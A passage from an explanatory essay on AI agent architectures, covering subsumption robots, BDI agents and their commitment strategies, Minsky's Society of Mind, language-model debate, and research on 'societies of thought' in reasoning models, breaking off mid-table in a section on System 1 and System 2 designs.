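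Brooks also notes that these early robots spent much of their computing time on perception and building the world model, and relatively little on planning and acting. Much of the difficulty therefore came before planning began, in work that a division into planner and executive left out.

### Dividing a robot by activity

Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called the standard design sense-model-plan-act. He proposed instead dividing the robot into modules that each produced a complete behaviour and had their own connection from the sensors to the motors. In his early robots, one layer kept the machine from hitting things, another made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places. When two layers sent conflicting signals, fixed wiring determined which one reached the motors. None of the modules corresponded to a traditional faculty, and the robot did not maintain a complete model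 of its surroundings.

The approach made the robot harder to explain or repair. Brooks held that its intelligence emerges from interactions with the world and between components, and accepted that it is sometimes hard to trace an action to one place in the system. A diagram with a Planner at least shows where control is supposed to lie, though it may be wrong.

Defenders of planning replied that long tasks need foresight. Bill Gates visited the Shakey project as a schoolboy in 1971 and later recalled that the robot "decided to move things around so it could go up a ramp". Moving things was useful only because it made a later step possible, and a robot that responds only to its present situation would not do it unless a programmer had anticipated that case. Hart likewise says that without STRIPS, Shakey's software could have achieved only goals that needed a single preprogrammed action.

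Agre and Chapman did not deny that some situations require looking ahead. Their program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin has to kick a cube sideways so that it stops against another cube, walk round it, and kick it again. A planner would represent this as a four-step plan. Pengi follows no stored plan and chooses its next move afresh at every moment, though it can take into account what might happen later. The example slightly favours this approach because the whole board is in view. On an errand across a city, most of the relevant facts are out of sight, and an agent that keeps no record of why it set out would have trouble working out the reason from what it can see along the way.

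Agre and Chapman's own account of plans still holds up. They compared using a plan to following spoken directions, where the listener has to work out how each instruction applies to the street in front of them. The plan is one resource among several and does not determine the action by itself. A language model that reads a list of steps from a "planner" component is much closer to this than to an executive that carries out each step mechanically, because it interprets the list together with everything else in its prompt.

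By 1991 several groups had put a symbolic planner on top of a reactive system of Brooks's kind. Brooks thought this only postponed the planner's limitations slightly. Any agent that plans, with or without a reactive layer, also has to decide how readily to drop a plan.

### Intention as a limit on deliberation

Michael Bratman's theory of human intention is one of the few philosophical theories that engineers have used almost directly as a design. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argued against the view, held by many philosophers, that an intention is just some combination of desires and beliefs. He objected that people often settle in advance on one of several options they find equally attractive. For example, someone who likes two routes to work equally well might decide on the northern one. Nothing in their desires favoured it, but the decision now guides what they do and lets a colleague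 who wants a lift know where to wait.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into an architecture. They started from the fact that thinking takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting should not keep reconsidering how to spend the afternoon. The decision gives it a problem to solve (how to get there) and lets it ignore options that would prevent it from attending. It can also plan the rest of the day on the assumption that it will be at the meeting.

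Plans in this sense are partial. An agent may decide to buy a book and leave open how to pay. This plan is compatible with spending all its cash at lunch until the agent adds an intention to pay for the book in cash.

In the architecture, a means-end reasoner proposes options for completing existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment. Every option then goes through a compatibility filter, which blocks those that clash with the agent's plans. During deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other and adopts new intentions.

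A filter like this could keep an agent committed to a bad plan, so Bratman and colleagues added an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a blocked option anyway. The override can waste time by triggering deliberation that ends with the agent keeping its old plan, or it can fail to trigger deliberation about an option the agent would have preferred.

Designers can't eliminate both kinds of error. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override is worth having only if it takes less computation than deliberation, and that if it always predicted the result of deliberation correctly, the agent would not need to deliberate. Bratman and colleagues did not specify what the override should contain, and Cariani considers the later proposals either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Cariani suggests reconsidering when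 a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no computation. Someone with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing in their home town that night, before working out what the hotel cancellation would cost.

Philosophers still disagree about whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires. Cariani argues that engineers don't need to wait for an answer, because intentions have a distinct function in the architecture either way. An "intention" here is a stored entry that blocks some options and raises questions about others. The entry would work the same way under a meaningless name, so this faculty label refers to a specific mechanism.

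### The BDI loop

A BDI agent is a program organised around stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe the BDI model as possibly the best known and best studied model of agents that reason about what to do. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute developed much of its practical form. Their air traffic management system, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport in the mid-1990s.

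Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, justify each of the three parts without appealing to psychology. No single sensor reading covers the whole situation at an airport, so the system has to store information about it, and they call this store beliefs. The system also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which they call desires. The wind may change while the system is calculating or acting, so it sometimes has to reconsider its choice of action to avoid carrying out plans that no longer work. But it would get little done if it reconsidered after every change. It therefore needs a record of its current choice, which they call intentions, and some way to limit how often it reconsiders.

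Their interpreter runs the following loop, given here in slightly plainer words:

```
set up the initial state
repeat
    options := generate_options(event_queue)
    chosen  := deliberate(options)
    add chosen to intentions
    execute the next action, if an intention calls for one now
    add new outside events to event_queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that are now impossible
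```

Rao and Georgeff admit this version is not practical. It assumes the agent draws every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no program can do. The working systems, PRS and dMARS, keep the loop but simplify what goes into it. Beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". The options come from a library of plans that people wrote in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of such plans, much like the stack programming languages use to track which procedure called which.

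The word "deliberate" overstates what a PRS agent does. People who deliberate can think of an option that nobody has mentioned, whereas a PRS agent can only choose among the plans in its library. If it does something foolish because the library has no suitable plan, the fault is in how the library was written, and improving how the agent chooses among plans would not have helped.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

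The last two lines of the loop are a commitment strategy, the rule that says when an agent may drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three such strategies in a logic of branching time. The logic treats the future as a tree, with a branch for each way things could go. "Inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one, and the symbol ◇ means "at some point from now on". For single-minded commitment the rule is

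INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) )

φ is what the agent intends to bring about, ⊃ means "implies", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that if an agent intends that φ will come about whatever happens, it keeps that intention on every branch until it believes φ is true or no longer believes φ is possible.

A blindly committed agent drops the intention only when it believes φ is true, so its formula ends at BEL(φ). An open-minded agent may also drop it when φ is no longer among its goals, so its formula has GOAL in place of the second BEL.

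Rao and Georgeff mention an instruction to land flight QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01. Suppose the wind changes and QF001 can't arrive before 19:04. A blindly committed agent keeps trying for 19:00, while single-minded and open-minded agents drop the intention and choose again. Suppose instead that the wind holds, but QF003 has a sick passenger and the controllers want it to land first. QF001 could still land at 19:00, so a single-minded agent keeps the old order. Only an open-minded agent responds to the controllers' new goal.

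The formulas are more useful than the everyday words, because the people in charge can use them to work out whether withdrawing an order will have any effect. In everyday English, "single-minded" is close to praise and "commitment" sounds like a virtue. The loop as written is single-minded. Removing its last line makes it blindly committed, and adding a line that drops any intention whose desire has gone makes it open-minded.

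The logic also yields the theorem that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has achieved what it intends. This follows from the rule that such an agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, and the axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever. The agent actually succeeds only if its beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff point out that the theorem holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions, so it can hardly explain how intending something helps an agent achieve it. The axioms specify how an agent must behave to count as committed, but a programmer still has to write an agent that behaves that way.

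Another result is that an agent can intend an action without intending the side effects it expects. For example, an agent may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that a filling always hurts, without intending the pain. This matches how people use the word "intend". It also means that an agent's list of intentions may leave out effects its designers can expect it to cause.

### Bold and cautious agents

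How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated world that Pollack and Ringuette built to study it. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes, while the simulation keeps changing the grid. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend heavily on the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole before it disappears. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of the available points that each agent collected.

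The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they detected sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared, while the bold agents kept moving towards holes that no longer existed.

This is good evidence that a commitment rule affects performance, since the agents differed only in that rule. But neither boldness nor caution makes an agent better in general, because the right setting can differ from one grid to another. The advantage of boldness also depends on how long the agent takes to replan. An agent that could replan instantly would lose nothing by doing so at every step. Pollack and Ringuette likewise accepted that an agent may not need a separate filter if its deliberation is extremely simple.

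In Tileworld, a toy environment, the experimenter controls how quickly holes appear and vanish. Designers of real systems have to guess the rate of change, which differs from one part of the world to another. In OASIS, Rao and Georgeff dealt with this by choosing which events would make an agent reconsider its plan. The agent that sets the landing sequence keeps it until all the aircraft have landed or the agent no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. A change in the wind alone doesn't make the agent recalculate the sequence, although standard decision theory would require it to.

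### Where the values are

A BDI agent's values can be in its plan library as well as in the component called Desires. In OASIS, each aircraft agent desires to reach its destination at its assigned time. One way to do that is to fly low at full speed, which burns a lot of fuel. Rao and Georgeff explain that the agents never consider this option because the plan library contains only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The designers built in the preference for saving fuel when they chose which plans to write.

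Suppose the airport wants to put speed ahead of fuel in an emergency. Changing the desired arrival time would make some difference, but no arrival time could produce the fast, low approach, because the agent has no such plan until somebody adds one. If the test is what would change the outcome, the plan library belongs to the locus of values along with the desires. The cost function that the sequencing agent uses to rank landing orders belongs there too, and arguably so does the commitment strategy, since it determines whether a change in the controllers' wishes has any effect.

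The desires themselves may not be stored anywhere. Rao and Georgeff note that a system can generate its objectives on the spot, with no lasting record. Many BDI programming languages take roughly this course. In AgentSpeak, a well-known language of this kind, a program receives a goal as an event, and a programmer writes a plan to handle it:

```
+!deliver(Parcel) : door_open <- enter; put_down(Parcel).
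```

The first part is the event "there is now a goal to deliver this parcel". The part after the colon is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the rest is what to do. When the event occurs and the agent believes the door is open, it puts the plan on its stack. The language doesn't require the word "deliver" to be connected to the parcel's actual location. If a neighbour has already taken the parcel in, an agent with this plan may still go in and try to put it down.

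A person normally notices when a desire has come true. A program can do this only if it stores a description of the desired state and compares it with its beliefs, as the formula for single-minded commitment does with φ. Researchers later proposed adding lasting goals of this sort to BDI languages, so that agents would notice when a goal had been achieved or made impossible by chance. The term "desire" was in use for years before all the languages had this mechanism.

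The labels still have practical uses. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a system can meet a BDI specification without separate data structures for the three attitudes. They recommend separate structures because these help the system communicate with people and should make it easier to build and maintain. In their strongest example, a team working on an air-combat simulation replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with BDI plans, and a change of tactics then took less than a day instead of two months. They credit a language in which users can express their knowledge "directly in terms of basic mental attitudes". But the new language also let users add a plan without changing the others, which alone could account for much of the time saved, so a fair test of the vocabulary would have kept the language and changed only the names.

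### The same three labels around a language model

Designers have since applied the BDI labels to language models in two ways. In one, the scaffold keeps a list of intentions and applies an explicit commitment rule, while the model supplies options or interprets events. In the other, the designer prompts the model to fill in fields called Belief, Desire and Intention and then choose an action, all in one call. A 2026 simulation of social capital takes the second approach.

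The shop's refund agent can illustrate the difference. A customer is returning a £40 lamp, and the agent has agreed to pay when the warehouse scans the parcel. The scan will take several days, and the customer may write again before then.

With fields alone, the model might write that it believes the parcel is in transit, desires a satisfied customer and intends to pay £40 on arrival. These words can affect the model's next action, but once the call ends, nothing makes the agent act on them. On the next message, the model fills in the fields again from the new prompt. It may well write the same intention, which makes the agent look committed, but it may also write a different one because the customer's second message was rude. Even if the scaffold copies the old fields into the new prompt, the model may not follow them. Such an agent is closer to one that chooses again at every step than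 to one that has intentions in Bratman's sense.

In the version with a commitment rule, the scaffold stores the promise as an entry with an amount, a condition for payment and conditions for dropping it. Each time something happens, ordinary code checks the entry:

1. If the warehouse has scanned the parcel, pay and delete the entry.
2. If the carrier has reported the parcel lost, delete the entry and call the model for a new plan.
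3. If the customer has withdrawn the return, delete the entry.
4. Otherwise, keep it.

Without its third line, the list would describe single-minded commitment, and the agent would refund the customer when the lamp arrived even if the customer had asked to cancel the return and get the lamp back. The third line makes the agent open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense. The list also saves time and money by reducing calls to the model, since the agent no longer reconsiders the refund when it receives a rude message about an unrelated lampshade. This is the benefit that Bratman and colleagues wanted from intentions.

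The rule can still produce the wrong result if the beliefs it checks are wrong, and some of those beliefs may come from the model. Suppose the customer writes, "I'm tempted to keep the lamp after all," and the model records this as a withdrawal. The code then follows the rule correctly but deletes a promise that the shop should have kept, because the model misread the message. A stricter commitment rule would hide this mistake by ignoring all withdrawals, including real ones.

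The shop could tell which kind of agent it had bought by changing only the customer's second message. If complaints, flattery and small talk sometimes change whether the agent pays for the lamp, either the agent has no working commitment rule or the rule is using false beliefs. The shop could find out which by checking the agent's log of stored entries, if the agent keeps one.

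## Society of Mind and debating models

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to explain intelligence as the work of a great many small parts, "each mindless by itself". A BDI agent keeps its intentions in one list and drops them according to one rule, but the mind Minsky proposed has no such central place. People now also use the word "society" for groups of language models that argue with one another, though a language model is very different from the parts Minsky described.

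### A builder made of switches

In the late 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot at MIT that could stack children's blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. The work took them and their students several years and hundreds of little programs. Much of the difficulty came from things adults never think about, such as not pulling a block out of the tower to put it on top.

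Minsky explains how a child builds a tower by dividing the work among simple agents. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, which switch on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Anyone who looked inside Builder would find a few switches and no knowledge of towers. Minsky therefore calls Builder by itself an "agent", which can't know anything, and Builder together with everything it switches on an "agency", which does know how to build towers.

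In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky defines an agent as any part of the mind that is, by itself, "simple enough to understand". If an agent has to do anything complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. This makes Dennett's condition a working rule. The MIT team had written programs for Builder, but other agents in the book, such as Sleep and Anger, are guesses about human minds.

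### Quarrels without a chairperson

Children also like to knock towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Wrecker and Builder both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls. Above these is Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. According to Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer two agents are in conflict, the weaker their shared superior becomes against its own rivals. If Wrecker is ready to smash the tower while Builder still has a block to add, and the conflict continues, Play-with-Blocks weakens, then Play does, and the child goes off to eat without any agent having weighed one aim against the other.

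Control therefore belongs to whichever agency is strongest at the moment, and Minsky sees no need for an agency at the top. The ranks aren't fixed either, since See may depend on Move to push a block out of the way, while Move depends on See to check that the arm's path is clear. An agency may also keep working after it loses control, so a child who has gone to bed can still imagine building towers.

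Minsky warns against taking the comparison between mental agents and human groups very far. Low-level agents lack the knowledge to negotiate or to adjust to each other's interference. Only a large agency, made of many agents, might manage a bargain such as waiting for one more block in return for a louder crash.

Minsky also rejects the idea of a central Self that runs the mind. He treats the self as a collection of ideas that people have about what their minds are like and ought to be like. The practical use of these ideas is to stop people from changing course so often that they never finish anything. Bratman thought intentions served much the same purpose. A BDI agent stays on course with a stored intention and a rule, but Minsky thinks people have to use indirect methods. He describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagining that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about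 to solve it. The annoyance kept him working. Minsky supposes that evolution removed more direct means of self-control because a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out.

An engineer looking for this child's values would have to look in several places, none of them labelled Desires. Changing End's test for "high enough" changes what the child builds, and strengthening Sleep relative to Play changes whether the child builds at all.

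### K-lines, censors and the B-brain

In Minsky's theory, memory also works by switching agents on. A K-line, short for "knowledge-line", attaches to the agents that are active when someone solves a problem. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again. Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT, compared this to smearing one's hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle. The paint rubs off on the tools used, so the red marks show which tools to take out next time.

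A K-line's attachments are weaker for very general goals and very fine details, so an adult building a house can reuse Find, Get and Put without also reactivating the plan for a tower or the finger movements for toy blocks. The refund agent's text file isn't selective in this way. It also changes only what the model reads, whereas a K-line changes which parts of the system are running.

*Society of Mind* (2015), a set of MIT Media Lab course slides, distinguishes two kinds of agents that hold activity back: suppressors and censors. A suppressor acts when a particular bad idea occurs, blocking the action until the person thinks of an alternative. A censor intercepts the states of mind that usually come before the idea. If a child tends to kick over a sister's tower after losing a game, a suppressor stops the kick, while a censor responds to the loss and steers the child's thoughts elsewhere.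 A censor depends on the same states of mind regularly preceding the bad idea, and it may also block harmless ideas that begin in the same way.

Minsky suspected that agents like censors make up the larger part of human memory. He thought psychologists had neglected them because "it is hard to study what people do not think". Engineers would have a similar problem with a software censor, because a successful one leaves no bad proposals to count. With a suppressor, they can count how often it has worked from a log of blocked actions.

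The B-brain is Minsky's device for letting a mind watch itself. The A-brain receives input from the world and acts on it. The B-brain has no connection to the world and instead receives input from the A-brain and acts on that. Minsky lists some things it might do:

- If A seems confused, inhibit what it is doing.
- If A is repeating itself, make it stop and do something else.
- If A is lost in detail, make it take a higher-level view.

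None of these requires B to understand what A is working on. Minsky compares B to a management consultant who can assess a client's way of working without knowing the client's profession. But B can mistake useful work for a fault. If A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may see only repetition and interrupt. Minsky also warns that if A and B watch each other too closely, the whole system may become unstable.

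By this standard, the Critic in the refund agent isn't a B-brain, because it works on the refund itself, as the Planner does. A few lines of scaffold code that stop the agent after five identical database searches would be much closer, though few designers would call them "reflection". This code couldn't detect a wrong refund amount, as the Critic might, but it doesn't share the model's blind spots.

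### When the agents became whole models

In the debate systems that researchers began publishing in 2023, the agents were language models. Typically, several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. After a few rounds, the system took the most common answer or had another model judge. Such a group looks like the committee that Minsky warned against, and it fails Dennett's condition, as the refund agent's Planner and Critic do. It may still improve the answers, but only measurement can show whether it does.

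A fair test of debate has to control for compute. If three models each answer once and then revise twice, the system generates nine answers, and the revisions take more compute because each model must also read what the others wrote. A fair baseline would use the same total compute to generate independent answers from one model and take a majority vote. Without that comparison, any gain might come from the extra attempts rather than the debate.

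In Han and Zhang's 2025 tests, the debate system ChatEval did hardly better on average than a single Qwen model. The tests did not equalise computation, so they can't show how well a vote would have done using as much computation as ChatEval. But they give little reason to expect much from debate itself.

The best case for debate over voting comes from research on people. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a dissertation on debate among language models, draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people are lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they judge other people's. About 90% of individuals fail the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, but small groups succeed 70 to 80% of the time if at least one member has the right idea. That member would usually lose a vote but can win a discussion, because the others can recognise a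 good argument they didn't think of.

Copies of one model are unlikely to benefit much from debate, because if one copy lacks an idea, the others probably do too. Pecher describes research on model debate as badly inconsistent, with small design changes producing very different results, and blames the habit of using large, similar models and encouraging them to cooperate. Pecher reports significant gains on questionnaire tasks from a suitably varied set of models, even when the models did poorly alone. This fits the theory, but variety can also improve a simple vote without debate. Showing that debate itself helps requires a comparison with a vote among the same varied models.

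### A society inside one text

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies Minsky's word "society" to the output of a single model. Reasoning models write a long passage of intermediate text before they answer. Kim and colleagues propose that this text resembles a conversation between people with different views, and that the resemblance helps explain why such models do better.

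They collected 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1 had been trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They used a third model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to count four behaviours in the models' responses: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

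After adjustment for the problem and the length of the text, R1's text was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain more than one question followed by its answer. The difference was 21 points for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciliation. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, differed from its ordinary counterpart in the same way.

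Gemini also identified the "perspectives" in each text by reading the whole text, estimating how many points of view it contained, and filling in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one. It then described each perspective's expertise and assigned every word to one of them. Gemini found five perspectives in R1's answer to a chemistry problem, including a sceptical "Critical Verifier" with the lowest possible score for agreeableness. It found seven when R1 was rewriting a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, one of which objected that a proposed version added "deep-seated", which was not in the original. It found only one perspective, a generalist, in V3's text.

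To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 human debates and gave them to Gemini. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the real numbers (rank correlation 0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

Gemini can clearly tell speakers apart in a text that has several. But every debate in the test had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often Gemini mistakes one speaker for several. Recordings of people solving problems aloud and alone would be a useful addition, because Gemini might well count someone who mutters "no, that can't be right" while doing a crossword as two or three people.

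### Turning up the surprise

Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity to test whether the voices help, which can't be established by counting them. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model derived from R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can often describe. From 32,768 features, they picked number 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. About 66% of its activity occurs in conversational text.

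At every step of writing they changed the activity in one middle layer of the model:

h′ = h + s·d

Here h is the original activity, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength of the push. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

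On 1,024 such puzzles, the model got 27.1% right without steering, 54.8% with s = 10 and 23.8% with s = −10. Pushing the feature up increased all four conversational behaviours, and the model also checked its results and went back to try other approaches more often. Pushing it down reduced them. Accuracy fell at strengths of 15 in either direction. Kim and colleagues attributed this to excessive steering and left those settings out.

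In the training experiment, a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with no reward for conversational behavior. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model's output showed more self-questioning and more conflict between perspectives. By step 120, it had begun to use "we". Reconciliation between perspectives hardly increased, so the model seems to have switched approaches more often than it combined them.

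Kim and colleagues then trained some models on examples before reinforcement learning. One group learned from dialogues in which two to four invented characters solved puzzles together. Another learned from correct solutions to the same puzzles in a single voice. The table gives their accuracy at different points during reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Single voice first |
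|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogues clearly helped early on. Whether the advantage lasts is less clear, because Kim and colleagues write in one place that the dialogue-trained models reach a higher final accuracy and in another that the two groups of models eventually converge. The examples also differ in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, the characters notice that they have missed the target and recalculate, while the sample single-voice solution goes straight to the answer and confirms it. A model could therefore learn how to recover from mistakes from the dialogues but not from the single-voice solutions. A fairer control would have one voice make and correct the same mistakes.

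### Does the conversation produce the answer?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this study in a wider argument against treating intermediate text as thought. They object that such analyses are often qualitative and "fail to establish direct connection" between the narrative in the text and the final result. A model trained on human writing will produce phrases that people use when they reason, whether or not the phrases serve the same function. People usually say "aha" when something has just changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the model's next step differs from the last only in having that word in the context.

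The objection counts against the perspectives that Gemini found. Gemini's description of a "Critical Verifier" is one model's interpretation of another's text, and it doesn't show that scepticism corrected the answer. The steering experiment is harder to dismiss, because Kim and colleagues changed something inside the model and the share of correct answers doubled. It also studies how intermediate text helps the model itself, rather than what a user can learn from it, and Kambhampati and colleagues exempt that kind of research from the objection.

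Still, the experiment amplified a feature for surprise, feature 30939, which is not the same as adding a second point of view. Amplifying it raised accuracy by almost 28 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also tried randomly chosen features, and the conversational ones improved accuracy by about 4 points more than the others did. Most of feature 30939's effect therefore probably comes from something more specific than being conversational.

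One possible explanation for the gain is persistence. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the unsteered model briefly tries to reach 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, then gives an answer that uses numbers it was never given. The steered model repeatedly writes "Wait" and tries new combinations until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Countdown rewards persistence because a player can check each attempt immediately and loses nothing by trying another. A feature that only kept the model from stopping too early could produce much of the gain, with the impression of several people talking as a by-product. Kim and colleagues adjust the counts of conversational behaviour for length, but not the headline accuracy figures.

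The result of steering downwards supports the same conclusion. All four conversational behaviours decreased, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. If these behaviours had contributed much to the unsteered model's accuracy, reducing them should have lowered it more.

Even on the most favourable reading, this result concerns one feature in a small derived model on one kind of puzzle. It doesn't explain why the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, does better at graduate chemistry. The evidence for R1 itself is a statistical model that attributes somewhat more than 20% of the accuracy advantage to social behaviours, and it relies on Gemini's counts rather than on any intervention. Kim and colleagues cautiously conclude that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it might be more than a side effect. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on that study,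 make a much stronger claim that the experiments don't support, writing in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like R1.

A more direct test would be to take texts that led to correct answers and rewrite each in a single flat voice, keeping every calculation and abandoned attempt. The model would then answer from the rewritten text. If accuracy held up, the search would have produced the correct answers and the voices would be a matter of style. If accuracy fell, Kim and colleagues would have much better evidence that the model reasons as a society.

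### Blaming a voice

Suppose the refund agent writes, in one passage, that the policy allows 30 days and this is day 50, then writes "Wait, a note extends it to 60," and pays the £900. Both statements come from the same weights and the same prompt. A reader could easily attribute them to two clerks, one strict and one generous, and conclude that the generous one made the mistake, but that division is a guess made after the event. The shop can't remove the generous clerk separately, because training the model to write less like that clerk changes the weights that also produce the strict one.

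What people can change for one participant without touching the others depends on the arrangement:

| Participants | What people can change for one of them alone |
|---|---|
| Minsky's agents | Its switches and connections |
| Voices in one text | Nothing |
| Separate calls to one model | Its instructions, the text it receives, and what the scaffold lets it do |
| Different models | All of that, and its weights |

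Responsibility can reasonably be assigned according to this table. If a separate reviewing call never received the returns policy, the fault lies with whoever wrote the code that assembles its prompt. If a single text presents two voices reaching agreement on a refund, their agreement is not a second opinion, so responsibility lies with the people who chose the model, wrote the prompt and let the scaffold issue the refund based on the result.

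Evans and colleagues propose governing large numbers of AI agents through roles, as a court does. They argue that a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, and that who fills them matters less. This idea is useful for separate calls to a model, since a scaffold can let one call block a payment and deny that power to another. But courts also make sure that the judge and the attorney are different people, while calls to one model share its blind spots. Evans and colleagues also hold that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, and three roles that share one set of weights come close to doing that. The shop could test how much this matters by giving the reviewing role to a different model and rerunning the old cases.

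## System 1 and System 2 in AI designs

AI designers have borrowed psychology's division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the pair famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Engineers have since given the name "System 2" to things that have little in common except that each is slower than something else: a reasoning program, a game-tree search, the larger of a robot's two neural networks, and a language model that writes at length before it answers.

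### Where the two systems came from

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, studied the Wason selection task, the logic puzzle that Pecher used in the case for debate. Four cards show B, L, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is B and 7, because only a B without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose B and 3, the two cards named in the rule. When the rule is "if there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", people still tend to choose B and 3, which is then correct.

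Wason and Evans also asked people to give reasons for their choices. With the negative rule, people explained correctly that they were looking for a card that would break it. With the ordinary rule, the same people made the usual mistake and justified that too. Wason and Evans concluded that one kind of process (type 1) had picked the cards and another (type 2) had produced the reasons afterwards. In this early version of the theory, the slow process justifies what the fast one has already chosen, rather than supervising it.

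Keith Stanovich and Richard West's *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) grouped similar theories in a two-column table headed System 1 and System 2. The first column listed terms such as automatic, associative, fast and undemanding, and the second listed controlled, rule-based, slow and demanding. Kahneman adopted the headings but warned readers that the two systems are "fictitious characters" that don't correspond to any part of the brain. He kept them because people follow a story about characters more easily than a description of processes. Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) returned to the term "types" of process because "system" wrongly suggests that there are exactly two underlying mechanisms.

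### Do the features go together?

The table is useful only if the words in each column usually apply together. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, argued that they often don't, and that nobody had said clearly what would count as evidence for two systems instead of one. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, objected that intuition also follows rules, sometimes the same ones as deliberation. In one of Gigerenzer's examples, a fielder catches a ball by adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze to the ball constant. Experienced players do this without knowing it, but a coach could also teach it explicitly.

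In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh considered whether a mental process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, but a two-system theory allows only two. A practised driver, for instance, drives intentionally but with little effort, which fits neither system.

Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied the same year that no current dual-process theorist claims the features always go together. They define a type 1 process as one that runs by itself once triggered, and a type 2 process as one that needs working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Type 1 processes are often fast and error-prone, but the definition doesn't require them to be either.

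That is a fair answer, but it narrows the theory. If a process is slow, it no longer follows that it is also logical or that it checks the fast process. Engineers who borrow the labels mostly want to make those inferences.

### Four designs under one name

The designs that use the label differ in ways that matter to anyone who has to run or repair them.

| Design | What starts the slow process | Can it overrule the fast one? | What the two share |
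|---|---|---|---|
| Two solvers with a controller (SOFAI) | The controller, if the fast answer looks doubtful and there is time | Yes | A record of past cases |
| Search around a network (AlphaGo) | Every move | Yes | The network, which the search consults throughout |
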